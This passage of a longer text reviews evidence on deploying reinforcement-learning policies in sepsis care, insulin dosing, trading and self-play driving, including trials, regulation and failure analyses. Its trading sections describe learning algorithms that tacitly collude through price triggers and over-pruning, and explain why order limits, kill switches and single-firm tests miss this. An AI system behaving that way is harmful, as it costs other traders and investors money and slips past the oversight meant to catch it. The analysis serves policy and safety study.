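The developers of the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis policy, later tested it for dangerous recommendations in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They followed AMLAS, the safety-case method that Imrie and colleagues later adapted for reinforcement learning. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, then counted them in 984,269 decision points from a public database of intensive-care records. Pressures in the table are mean arterial pressures.

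| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it was possible | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure is low and the patient probably has too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose when blood pressure is normal and the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

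In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made. The difference was not statistically significant for patients who probably had too little fluid. The test treated decisions as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the other differences are probably less certain than they look.

The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors. Festor and colleagues found that doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure, and suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. The records don't show what a doctor saw at the bedside. Some of the decisions counted as hazards may therefore have been right, and the AI Clinician gets credit for avoiding them.

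Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they chose by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original policy.

That is a small improvement for decisions that Festor and colleagues call "obviously" dangerous, and it shows why Zhao's warning about penalties matters. The way the AI Clinician describes patients may be part of the problem. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) explains that the AI Clinician sorts every patient into one of 750 states. If a state includes patients with dangerously low blood pressure and others without, the policy has to recommend the same dose for all of them.

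A shield could check each patient's actual blood pressure and block all four hazards. It would then have to substitute a safe dose, and doctors often disagree about which dose is safe in sepsis.

The study also estimated the value of each policy from the records: about 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained one. If the scale was still 100 points for survival and −100 for death, these values imply that about half of the doctors' patients died and that at least 99.75% would survive under the original AI Clinician, neither of which is believable. According to *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, Imperial College London's registration of a later study, sepsis kills about 19% of the people it affects in the UK each year (48,000 of 250,000). The registration predicts that the AI Clinician could reduce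 deaths by 10% in relative terms, which would lower that rate to about 17%.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The hazard count supports the safety claim, but the value estimates are so implausible that they provide very little evidence about performance.

### Silent deployment in London

The later study, XP1, tested the AI Clinician in silent deployment, or "shadow mode", in two London hospital trusts. Off-duty intensive-care doctors looked at batches of patient data. They entered the doses they would give, saw the AI Clinician's doses, and could then change their answers. They also rated each suggested dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

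XP1 also recorded how often the necessary data were available, how long the system took to respond and how often it froze. Researchers can't measure these things from old records, which give them every test result at once, while a live system has to wait for the laboratory. The study's recruitment target was only 15, which may be enough to find a broken data feed but not a rare dangerous recommendation.

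Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, in which doctors would see the recommendations on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. The team planned to enrol 64 patients and doctors in total to find out whether a large randomised trial would be feasible. The registration lists the study as not yet enrolling. According to the registration, XP1 allowed the team to check the algorithm's safety, but no figures are given.

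Neither study appears to have published results by December 2026. Eight years after the original paper, the public evidence on the AI Clinician consists of analyses of old records and experiments in which doctors judged patient scenarios. The lack of results may have ordinary causes, such as a shortage of funding or staff. But if XP1 found that the data feed was unreliable or that doctors rejected many of the doses, other developers would benefit from knowing.

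### An insulin policy and its first 16 patients

The insulin system from Shanghai, RL-DITR, got further, reaching a trial with 16 patients. Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared its doses with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. Its doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

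This comparison measures agreement with experts, so it can't show that the program is better than they are. If the program had found a better dose than the panel's, the score would count it as an error.

In a second comparison, experts reviewed plans for 45 patients without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Endocrinologists then judged the program's plans at the bedside for 20 patients on the ward. They reviewed the plans again at least two weeks later and adopted 77.5% of them, more than they had the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but doctors can come to trust a program even if its advice is poor.

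In the 16-patient trial, average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last 24 hours of a five-day stay. The share of time in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 86%. Time below the range barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, so although RL-DITR may have worked well, the trial doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the reason the 16 patients improved. They had come to hospital because their glucose was badly controlled, and regular meals and daily attention from specialists would probably have helped them anyway. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall in glucose, from 204 to 142 mg/dL over seven days, in 23 patients at the same hospital whose doses came from a program that didn't use reinforcement learning.

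### The randomised trial of 149 inpatients

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a program from the effect of being in hospital. Ying and colleagues ran one at three Shanghai hospitals between October 2021 and September 2022. It was not the next stage of RL-DITR, although the two teams share several members and their trials overlapped.

Fudan University's *Study to Assess the Efficacy and Safety of iNCDSS* is a trial of Chen and colleagues' XGBoost system. Its registration cites their 23-patient study, by registration number, as the basis for the trial. Because iNCDSS uses XGBoost rather than reinforcement learning, the trial provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

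The study is still a good model for a trial of a learned policy. It randomly assigned patients to receive insulin doses set either by the program, subject to a doctor's approval, or by endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Patients didn't know which group they were in. All of them wore glucose sensors, but the doctors made their decisions without seeing the sensor data.

The researchers designed the trial to show that the program was *noninferior*, meaning not much worse than the doctors. They chose 6 percentage points, about 86 minutes a day, as the largest acceptable loss of time in range. The program would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lay above −6 percentage points.

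Patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The program passed, but the trial didn't show that it was better than the doctors, because the interval includes zero. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 39 minutes a day in range to a gain of nearly two hours.

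No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode requiring another person's help. The program's group had 75 of the 149 patients, so by the rule of three the true rate with the program could still be as high as 4%.

The result also depends on the setting. The patients were in specialist diabetes wards, and the trial excluded people with serious infections, severe kidney disease or surgery during their stay. A doctor reviewed every dose and accepted nearly all of them, so the trial tested the program and a specialist together. Five days is too short to show any effect on the damage that high glucose does over years.

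A program like this would be most useful where there are few diabetes specialists. Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* is a randomised trial in that setting, with 140 patients planned, and was still recruiting in August 2025.

### Other insulin trials

For *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues searched three medical databases up to July 2026 for randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment. They found seven, including Ying and colleagues' trial, and describe none of the systems as using reinforcement learning, even though insulin dosing is one of the most popular test problems in the field.

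Most of the trials were small, and one had six participants. In two others, an adaptive dose calculator did no better than an ordinary one. The clearest benefit came from a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reported their glucose to an Amazon Alexa voice assistant at home and received a new insulin dose. About 81% of them reached their glucose target within eight weeks, compared with 25% of those receiving standard care.

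The voice assistant set doses using fixed rules that clinicians had approved. It seems to have helped mainly by adjusting doses more often, 7.3 times per patient on average compared with 1.6 under standard care. A reinforcement learning policy could outperform usual care in a trial for the same reason. To find out whether the learning helps, researchers would need to compare the policy with simple rules applied equally often.

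### Trials in which the algorithm keeps learning

The policies in the Shanghai trials stayed fixed while patients used them, but some phone apps that send health prompts keep learning during a trial. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies on encouraging physical activity, with helping to establish the *micro-randomised trial* for testing such apps.

In a micro-randomised trial of an app, each person is randomised every time the app could send a prompt, rather than only once. If 40 people each have five possible prompts a day for six weeks, the trial contains 8,400 random choices. Researchers can then compare, for example, the number of steps people take in the half hour after a prompt with the number they take when the app doesn't send one.

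This design can measure small, short-term effects with few participants. It provides much weaker evidence about health, because someone who walks more after a prompt may walk less later in the day. People may also start to ignore the prompts after a few weeks. Zhao points out that a missing response can mean that someone has lost interest, so treating missing data as neutral can make an annoying app look harmless.

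A learning algorithm makes the analysis harder because it changes the probability of each option as it learns. Suppose it estimates that prompts work well in the evening and starts sending them 99% of the time. Only one evening in 100 then has no prompt, so researchers have almost nothing to compare the others with. They can prevent this by keeping the probability between limits such as 20% and 80%, though the app will then sometimes choose the option that looks worse. They also need to record the probability behind every choice, since they can't reliably reconstruct it later. Zhao recommends reporting these probabilities as part of the policy, along with the rules for when the app may send a prompt.

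Someone also has to monitor the algorithm during the trial. If a software update stops a phone from counting steps, the algorithm may receive zeros and learn that prompts are useless. When the algorithm pools data from all users, one group's faulty phones can change the prompts that everyone else gets. A sensible monitoring plan would include checking incoming data before each update, watching for sudden changes in how often the app sends prompts, and returning to a fixed policy if something looks wrong. Zhao gives similar advice for systems in routine use, including checking outcomes in separate groups of patients.

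As with driving software, updates also make a safety record harder to interpret. Suppose an insulin policy treats 300 patients without a severe event, and its developers update it after every 30. If the policy had stayed the same, this record would rule out severe-event rates above about 1%. Because each version treated at most 30 patients, the record rules out only rates above about 10% for any one version.

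### Changing an approved device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when it authorises medical software that will later change. A maker normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device that rarely changes, such as a heart valve, better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

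Since the end of 2022, US law has let device makers ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts in each plan. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What the maker sets out | Example for an insulin program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether every hospital will get the same version | Retraining twice a year on new records, with the same dose limits |
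| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests and pass marks, and how updates reach users | No release unless the new version passes set tests on patients from hospitals not used in training |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The new version may suit recent patients better but overdose those with a rare condition |

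The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. Changes outside the plan, such as extending an adult insulin program to children, still need new authorisation. Few makers have used these plans so far.

The guidance allows automatic updates, so the rules don't exclude continual learning in principle, but the planned changes have to be specific enough for the maker to test. Retraining twice a year fits that requirement fairly well, while a policy that adjusts itself after every patient fits badly because it would have to pass its tests again before it could be used on the next one.

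Even occasional updates to a treatment policy are also hard to test, because old records lack the outcomes of doses that patients didn't receive. A change control plan can save paperwork, but the maker would still have to rely on off-policy evaluation or a simulator for each update, or run another trial.

### Software that needs no approval

Some treatment software can reach US hospitals without any FDA review. A law passed in 2016 exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

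- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

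The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The AI Clinician would probably not qualify for the exemption. The FDA doesn't extend it to time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review the reasons for a recommendation, and sepsis can kill within hours. Even with more time, the reasons would be hard to review, since they are the average outcomes of past patients in one of 750 states.

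A program that suggests tomorrow's insulin dose comes closer to qualifying for the exemption. A doctor on a morning round has time to think about the dose, and the program might use only a few finger-prick readings a day. If it used a continuous glucose sensor, the FDA would regard the readings as a pattern, and the exemption wouldn't apply. The 2026 change may not help much either, because more than one dose is usually appropriate, such as 18 or 20 units. The hardest condition for a neural network to meet is that the doctor can review the basis for its suggestion, because showing the patient's recent glucose readings doesn't explain why the network chose 18 units.

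If a program qualifies, its maker does not need a trial or a change control plan before selling it. The hospital then has to decide what evidence to demand and whether to ask for it again after each update.

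## Trading algorithms that learn

A trading firm, like a hospital using exempt software, largely has to judge the evidence for itself. European rules require firms to test their algorithms, but each firm runs its own tests and authorises the release. These tests can catch a mistake in one firm's orders, but they work much less well when several algorithms learn in the same market, because each algorithm can pass its own tests while together they make trading more expensive for everyone else.

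### Where finance uses reinforcement learning

The most natural use of reinforcement learning in trading is probably *execution*, which means splitting a large order into smaller ones. The policy chooses how much to sell at each step, and the reward is the money from the sale. A policy can also set prices for *market making*, which means offering both to buy and to sell an asset and earning the *spread*, the gap between the two prices. In *hedging*, the policy decides how much of one asset to hold to offset possible losses on another. A policy can also speculate by trading on information that others lack.

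There is plenty of research on these uses but little evidence of deployment. The clearest case is an order type at the US stock exchange Nasdaq, in which orders wait briefly before they can trade and a learned policy adjusts the wait. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the SEC, the US securities regulator, has approved this order type. They also mention trading platforms that endorse learning bots and hedge funds that have adopted AI, but such announcements rarely include how much money a policy controls.

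ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, says in a briefing on algorithmic trading that some firms generate trading signals with advanced methods, which can include reinforcement learning. A conventional algorithm then turns the signals into orders, often with no human involved. Goldstein says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, that no data are available on which traders rely on which algorithms.

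*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for about 92% of currency trading in 2019. That figure includes algorithms that follow fixed rules, so it doesn't show how much trading was done by algorithms that learn.

### Why backtests mislead

A *backtest* runs a policy on past prices to estimate how much it would have earned, but those prices don't include the effect the policy's own orders would have had.

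Lillo and Macrì use a standard model of how a seller's orders move prices. Each share sold lowers the market price for all later batches by $0.001. Each share in a batch also lowers the price received for every share in that batch by $0.002, but this effect disappears before the next batch. From a starting price of $10, selling 100 shares at once brings in 100 × $0.20 = $20 less than selling them all at $10. Selling them in ten batches of ten brings in $6.50 less. In a backtest where the recorded price stays at $10, both methods appear to cost nothing, so training on it does not reward a policy for spreading out the sale.

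Rivals may also have changed their strategies since the prices were recorded. Developers can instead let several learning algorithms trade in a simulated market, and such experiments have produced the main evidence on collusion.

### Two speculators and a market maker

Dou and colleagues built a simulated market with two learning speculators. In each period, a new asset is traded and then expires at its true value. The speculators know that value in advance, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. Noise traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the total and sets a price, using past data to estimate the asset's value from the orders. Some investors, such as pension funds buying protection, buy more when the price is low without trying to infer the asset's value from it.

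A speculator earns (*v* − *p*) × *x*, where *v* is the true value, *p* the price and *x* the number of units bought. A larger order earns the margin *v* − *p* on more units, but it also moves the price towards the true value, which shrinks the margin for both speculators. If they acted as a cartel, they would both place smaller orders and earn more.

Each speculator uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action. After each trade it updates one entry:

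$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to all earlier ones. The state consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. At first the speculators choose orders at random, and over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't communicate or see each other's orders.

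The study calls an outcome collusive if the speculators earn more than they would by competing and if either could gain in the short term, at the other's expense, by trading differently. This definition depends on behaviour, whereas legal definitions usually depend on an agreement or intent. The speculators earned profits above the competitive level both when the noise traders' orders were small and when they were very large, but for different reasons.

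### Price triggers in a quiet market

When noise traders had little influence, the speculators earned profits about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to what a cartel would earn. They achieved this with a *price-trigger strategy*. Both placed small orders as long as the last price was close to what small orders would produce. After a large price move, both placed large orders for a period or two, which reduced their profits.

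Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected outside order. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading, as expected if speculators react only above a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price from the state, the speculators could no longer react to it, and the extra profit fell to zero.

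The speculators' algorithms learn the threat by trial and error, without being programmed to make it and without any model of their rival. Large orders do better on average against a rival that trades at random, so both speculators begin by favouring them. As random exploration fades, both place large orders, the price moves a long way and profits are poor. The algorithms therefore learn low values for the states that follow a large price move. A large order after a small price move leads to one of these states, so its estimated value also falls, eventually below that of a small order. The speculators then place small orders after small price moves and large orders after large ones.

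### Bad luck in a noisy market

When noise traders dominated the price, the speculators couldn't use it to monitor each other, but their profits still exceeded the competitive level. When the researchers forced one of them to place a larger order, it gained and its rival lost, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to *over-pruning*, in which an algorithm abandons a good action after bad luck.

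In an invented example, an aggressive trade earns 5 on average if the rival is cautious and 3 if the rival is aggressive. A cautious trade earns 4 and 2 in the same two cases. Each trader therefore earns more on average by being aggressive, whatever the rival does, but both earn less when both are aggressive (3 each) than when both are cautious (4 each).

Suppose the rival is cautious and a trader has estimated both values correctly, at 5 and 4. It makes the aggressive trade, a large random order moves the price against it, and it earns −5. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring later rewards, the new estimate is

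$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 0$$

The trader's estimate for the cautious trade is still 4, so it switches to that trade. Unless it explores at random, it won't make the aggressive trade again, so it won't correct its estimate of 0. A lucky profit of 15 would only temporarily raise the estimate to 10, because the trader would keep making the aggressive trade and ordinary results would bring the estimate back towards 5. If both traders give up the aggressive trade after bad luck, each earns 4 instead of 3.

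With a learning rate of 0.01, one loss of 5 lowers the estimate only to 4.9. Pushing it below 4 would take 11 such losses in a row, or a longer run of mostly bad luck. This fits the experiments, in which higher learning rates led to higher collusive profits when the market was noisy.

These profits come from other people's losses. In the quiet market, the speculators earned about 54 each and the investors lost about 108. In the noisy market, the investors lost about 88 and the noise traders about 20. Collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more.

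### Sellers and market makers

Lillo and Macrì studied two algorithms that must each sell 100 shares of the same asset in ten steps. The table applies their price model to two simple schedules, leaving out random price changes and the order of trades within a step. "Evenly" means selling ten shares at every step, and "fast" means selling 20 shares at each of the first five steps.

| Schedules | Cost to A | Cost to B |
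|---|---|---|
| Both sell evenly | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| A sells fast, B evenly | $10.00 | $13.50 |
| Both sell fast | $12.00 | $12.00 |

Each seller lowers its own costs by selling fast, whatever the other does, but both would have lower costs if they both sold evenly than if they both sold fast. The real experiment allowed many more schedules and used neural networks instead of tables. In the least noisy market, most of the 20 training runs ended with average costs between the competitive level and the lowest joint cost. In noisier markets, about half of the runs did. In many of the other runs, one algorithm sold faster, which lowered its own costs and raised the other's.

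The pattern persisted even when volatility differed by a factor of ten million between training and testing. Lillo and Macrì don't call it proven collusion, because they did not test whether either algorithm punishes the other for selling faster. They warn that it could still harm other traders, because prices take longer to reflect the sellers' information when they sell more slowly.

Market-making algorithms that learn can keep prices too high. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) describes simulations by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which the algorithms' prices fell at first and then stalled, sometimes at almost twice the competitive level. Reducing the *tick size*, the smallest step by which a price can change, sometimes widened the spread in the simulations, even though it should make undercutting a rival easier. This happened because each algorithm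 had more prices to try and learned less about each. US regulators have moved towards cutting the tick size for some stocks from one cent to half a cent.

### Would better learners collude less?

More sample-efficient algorithms would probably collude less in noisy markets, because they get better estimates from the same trades and so should abandon fewer good strategies by mistake. Lillo and Macrì cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which simple Q-learners cooperated because they had explored too little, while more sophisticated algorithms did not cooperate. In the HEC simulations, the market makers might have needed billions of trades to learn to compete properly. Sample efficiency is different from a high learning rate, which makes an algorithm react faster but also forget faster.

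In quiet markets, greater efficiency could worsen collusion, because a price trigger is an effective strategy rather than a mistake. The speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one period per second of US trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years, and few markets stay the same for that long. A more efficient algorithm might learn the strategy before conditions change. Giving the speculators a longer memory of past prices also raised their collusive profits.

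Robustness could have a similar effect. Dou and colleagues compare over-pruning to an aversion to risk, and a robust policy is cautious by design. In the invented example, a trader that prepares for a loss of 5 will choose the cautious trade even if it has estimated every average correctly. Two such traders would each earn 4, with no need for a price trigger or a learning error. None of these experiments used robust algorithms, so this is only a prediction, but robustness may protect one firm while costing everyone else money.

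Competition between firms might limit the problem. In the noisy market, a speculator with a low learning rate did well against a rival with a high one, so each has a reason to improve its algorithm. But if both use very low rates, both earn less. In a further experiment, Dou and colleagues report, speculators that could also learn which rate to use could settle on high rates that kept their joint profits up. Rival firms seem less likely to do the same, since they pay people to find better algorithms and can't see each other's settings.

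### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but an algorithm won't change its behavior just because it is in one. But the simulated market differs from real ones, where speculators rarely know an asset's exact value, face far more than one rival and use different software. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept.

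In the quiet market, collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew beyond about four. In the HEC simulations, more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level. The evidence for the noisy market is confusing, because Dou and colleagues report that collusion rose with the number of speculators but call this consistent with a theorem that predicts a fall.

Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations as real-world evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level. But traders can't see rivals' orders the way petrol stations can see each other's posted prices, and have to guess at them from a noisy market price. Nobody can do a comparable study of a financial market until someone has data on who uses which algorithm.

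Goldstein describes follow-up simulations in which more capable algorithms, which could plan ahead, pushed a price above its true value and then sold to investors who buy whatever is rising (also covered in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). Unlike deliberate market manipulation, this can happen without the firm intending it. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November of collusive behaviour and greater volatility.

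### Order limits, kill switches and stress tests

ESMA's February 2026 briefing gives European supervisors non-binding guidance on how to apply the existing, binding rules on algorithmic trading.

| Control | What the firm has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders that exceed set limits on price, value, volume, messages or repeated execution | Orders within the limits can still do harm together |
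| Kill function | Be able to cancel orders and stop the algorithm | The firm still owns what it has bought |
| Stress test | Show that its systems can process twice the highest volume of the past six months | The systems may cope with the volume while the policy trades badly |
| Retesting | Test again after every material change | Many small changes may never count as material |

A pre-trade limit is a simple kind of shield. In its briefing, ESMA distinguishes *hard blocks*, which traders can't override, from *soft blocks*, which warn traders that an order is near a limit. A firm must have hard blocks, and changing one should involve its risk and compliance staff. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well.

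Limits on single orders aren't enough when an algorithm splits a large order. Suppose a firm wants to sell 10,000 shares in batches of 100 and blocks any order above 500. If a fault makes the algorithm send 1,000 batches, it sells 100,000 shares without breaking the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total as well.

These controls exist because simple errors can do great damage. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls and found that most firms had them, but practices varied and weren't always robust.

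A kill function also depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. European rules require both the trader and an independent risk team to monitor an algorithm in real time. Stopping an algorithm can itself do harm. If many market makers withdraw during the same crisis, people who need to sell will have fewer buyers, even though each firm has acted prudently.

### Small updates that add up

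Learning algorithms are a particular problem for the retesting rule. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retrains its policy every night and each new version places orders 1% larger than the last. The firm retests only if a new version differs from the previous one by more than 5%, so it never retests, even though the orders are twice as large after 70 nights. If the firm compared each version with the last tested version, it would retest after five nights. This comparison takes almost no extra work, but it only catches changes in what the firm measures. If the firm measures average order size, for example, it could miss a policy becoming much more aggressive during a crash while that average stays the same.

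According to the briefing, retesting would be good practice after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. A firm that retrains every night can automate much of the retesting. If a policy updates after every trade, the firm would have to freeze it between tests or limit how much it can change.

ESMA also says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. National regulators have started to act on the briefing. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that Dutch firms must focus this year's self-assessments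 on AI, among other subjects.

### The gap in US bank guidance

US banks have separate guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losing money by relying on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance recommends that independent experts challenge a model, and that banks normally validate it before first use and keep comparing its output with real results.

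The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It leaves out generative AI and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, but it covers other kinds of AI. It doesn't define "agentic", a term usually applied to systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

The guidance could be read as covering trading policies or excluding them. If a neural network estimates the cost of selling at different speeds and a person chooses the speed, the network is clearly a model. If the network also sends the orders, it still produces estimates, but it acts on its own in pursuit of a goal. The regulators may have meant mainly to exclude agents built on language models, in which case trading policies remain covered. On a literal reading, though, a bank could take a policy out of the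 guidance by giving it more autonomy.

The consequences are limited because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also tells banks to choose suitable controls for systems it doesn't cover. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't apply to independent hedge funds and trading firms. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agentic AI.

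Even when a policy is covered, some of the recommended checks are weak. Backtesting, for example, leaves out the effect of the bank's own orders. SR 26-2 also recommends that banks consider how their models interact, but a bank can't do this for its rivals' models.

### What tests of single firms miss

Colluding speculators place smaller orders than competing ones, so an order limit won't stop them. They make steady profits and give a monitoring team no obvious reason to use the kill function.

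Testing an algorithm against a standard opponent could miss the problem too. Lillo and Macrì trained one algorithm against a rival that always followed the competitive schedule, and it learned to compete. When both sellers were learning, algorithms of the same type often had lower costs than they would have had under competition. Goldstein therefore argues that analysing each algorithm on its own isn't enough.

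He also thinks that regulators may have to stop relying on proof of communication or intent. They have looked for messages between people because they believed that people could hardly fix prices without them (Fortune, 2025), but two Q-learners leave no such messages.

Without that requirement, it is hard to say what a firm has done wrong. MLex (2026) reports that Posner, a speaker at an antitrust conference in Washington, expects it to be difficult to tell algorithms that set prices reasonably from those that take rivals' prices into account. Over-pruning, where the algorithms don't react to each other at all, is even harder to judge. A trader may place small orders because it has learned badly, or because its owner dislikes risk. Researchers can calculate the competitive profit in a simulation and compare it with what the traders earn, but nobody knows that figure in a real market, where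 an excess of 10% would be easy to mistake for skill.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Better algorithms might solve the problem if the current ones collude because they explore too little, but might not help if they have learned price triggers. Fining the owners for conspiracy makes little sense when the cause is too little exploration.

Regulators could run several firms' algorithms together in a simulated market, force one to place a larger order and see whether the others respond as Dou and colleagues' speculators did. They could also compare profits with the competitive level, which would reveal over-pruning. But firms would have to disclose some of their most valuable secrets, the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and an algorithm that kept learning might behave differently a month later.

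Other proposals would change market rules instead. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, simulated three types of learning trader using cryptocurrency prices. Traders that followed the crowd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that rules should target particular behaviours rather than set the same volatility or turnover limits for everyone. The study was a pilot with three currencies. To apply such rules, a regulator would first have to identify each trader's type.

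Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback remains if people can no longer understand or predict what AI traders will do. This wouldn't require proof of collusion. But each segment would have fewer buyers and sellers than the whole market, so trading could become more expensive even when the algorithms were behaving well.

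## Driving policies trained in simulation

Trading algorithms that learn in the same market can end up behaving in ways that cost other people money. Developers of driving policies deliberately train learners together, because simulated traffic made up of other learners takes almost no resources to produce and becomes more challenging as they improve. In self-play, the cars share one policy but have different destinations.

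### How self-play trains a driver

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built the Gigaflow simulator at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on 136 km of road that it stretches, skews and flips for variety. The traffic is unscripted. Each car gains reward for reaching waypoints and keeping to its lane, and loses it for hitting something, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light or accelerating too sharply.

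Driving policies improve slowly during training. In one diagnostic test, a crash blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every car got through reliably.

Gigaflow draws new reward weights for each car in each episode so that the policy learns to drive among different kinds of drivers. Some cars put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Their sizes also vary, from roughly a pedestrian's footprint to a vehicle 7 metres long. When controlling a car, the policy receives that car's weights and size but not the weights of other cars, so it has to be ready for any kind of driver. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes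 brake hard for no reason. Training excludes these drivers' own actions, so the policy learns to avoid them without learning to drive like them.

Discounting makes future rewards count for less, so a simulated driver can earn more reward by running a long red light than by waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, so cars with a heavy penalty for running them never gained by doing so. In later tests, the cars also waited at much longer lights.

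The driving style can still be adjusted after training. If someone lowers the weight on red lights, the same network becomes more likely to run them. Approval therefore has to cover the settings as well as the network.

### Three benchmarks and 17.5 years

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them or on human driving data. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recorded traffic. The policy beat the previous best result on all three benchmarks, scoring 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planners.

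The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan rewards progress and does not penalise running red lights. Doing well on both suggests that the policy was not exploiting either benchmark's scoring rules.

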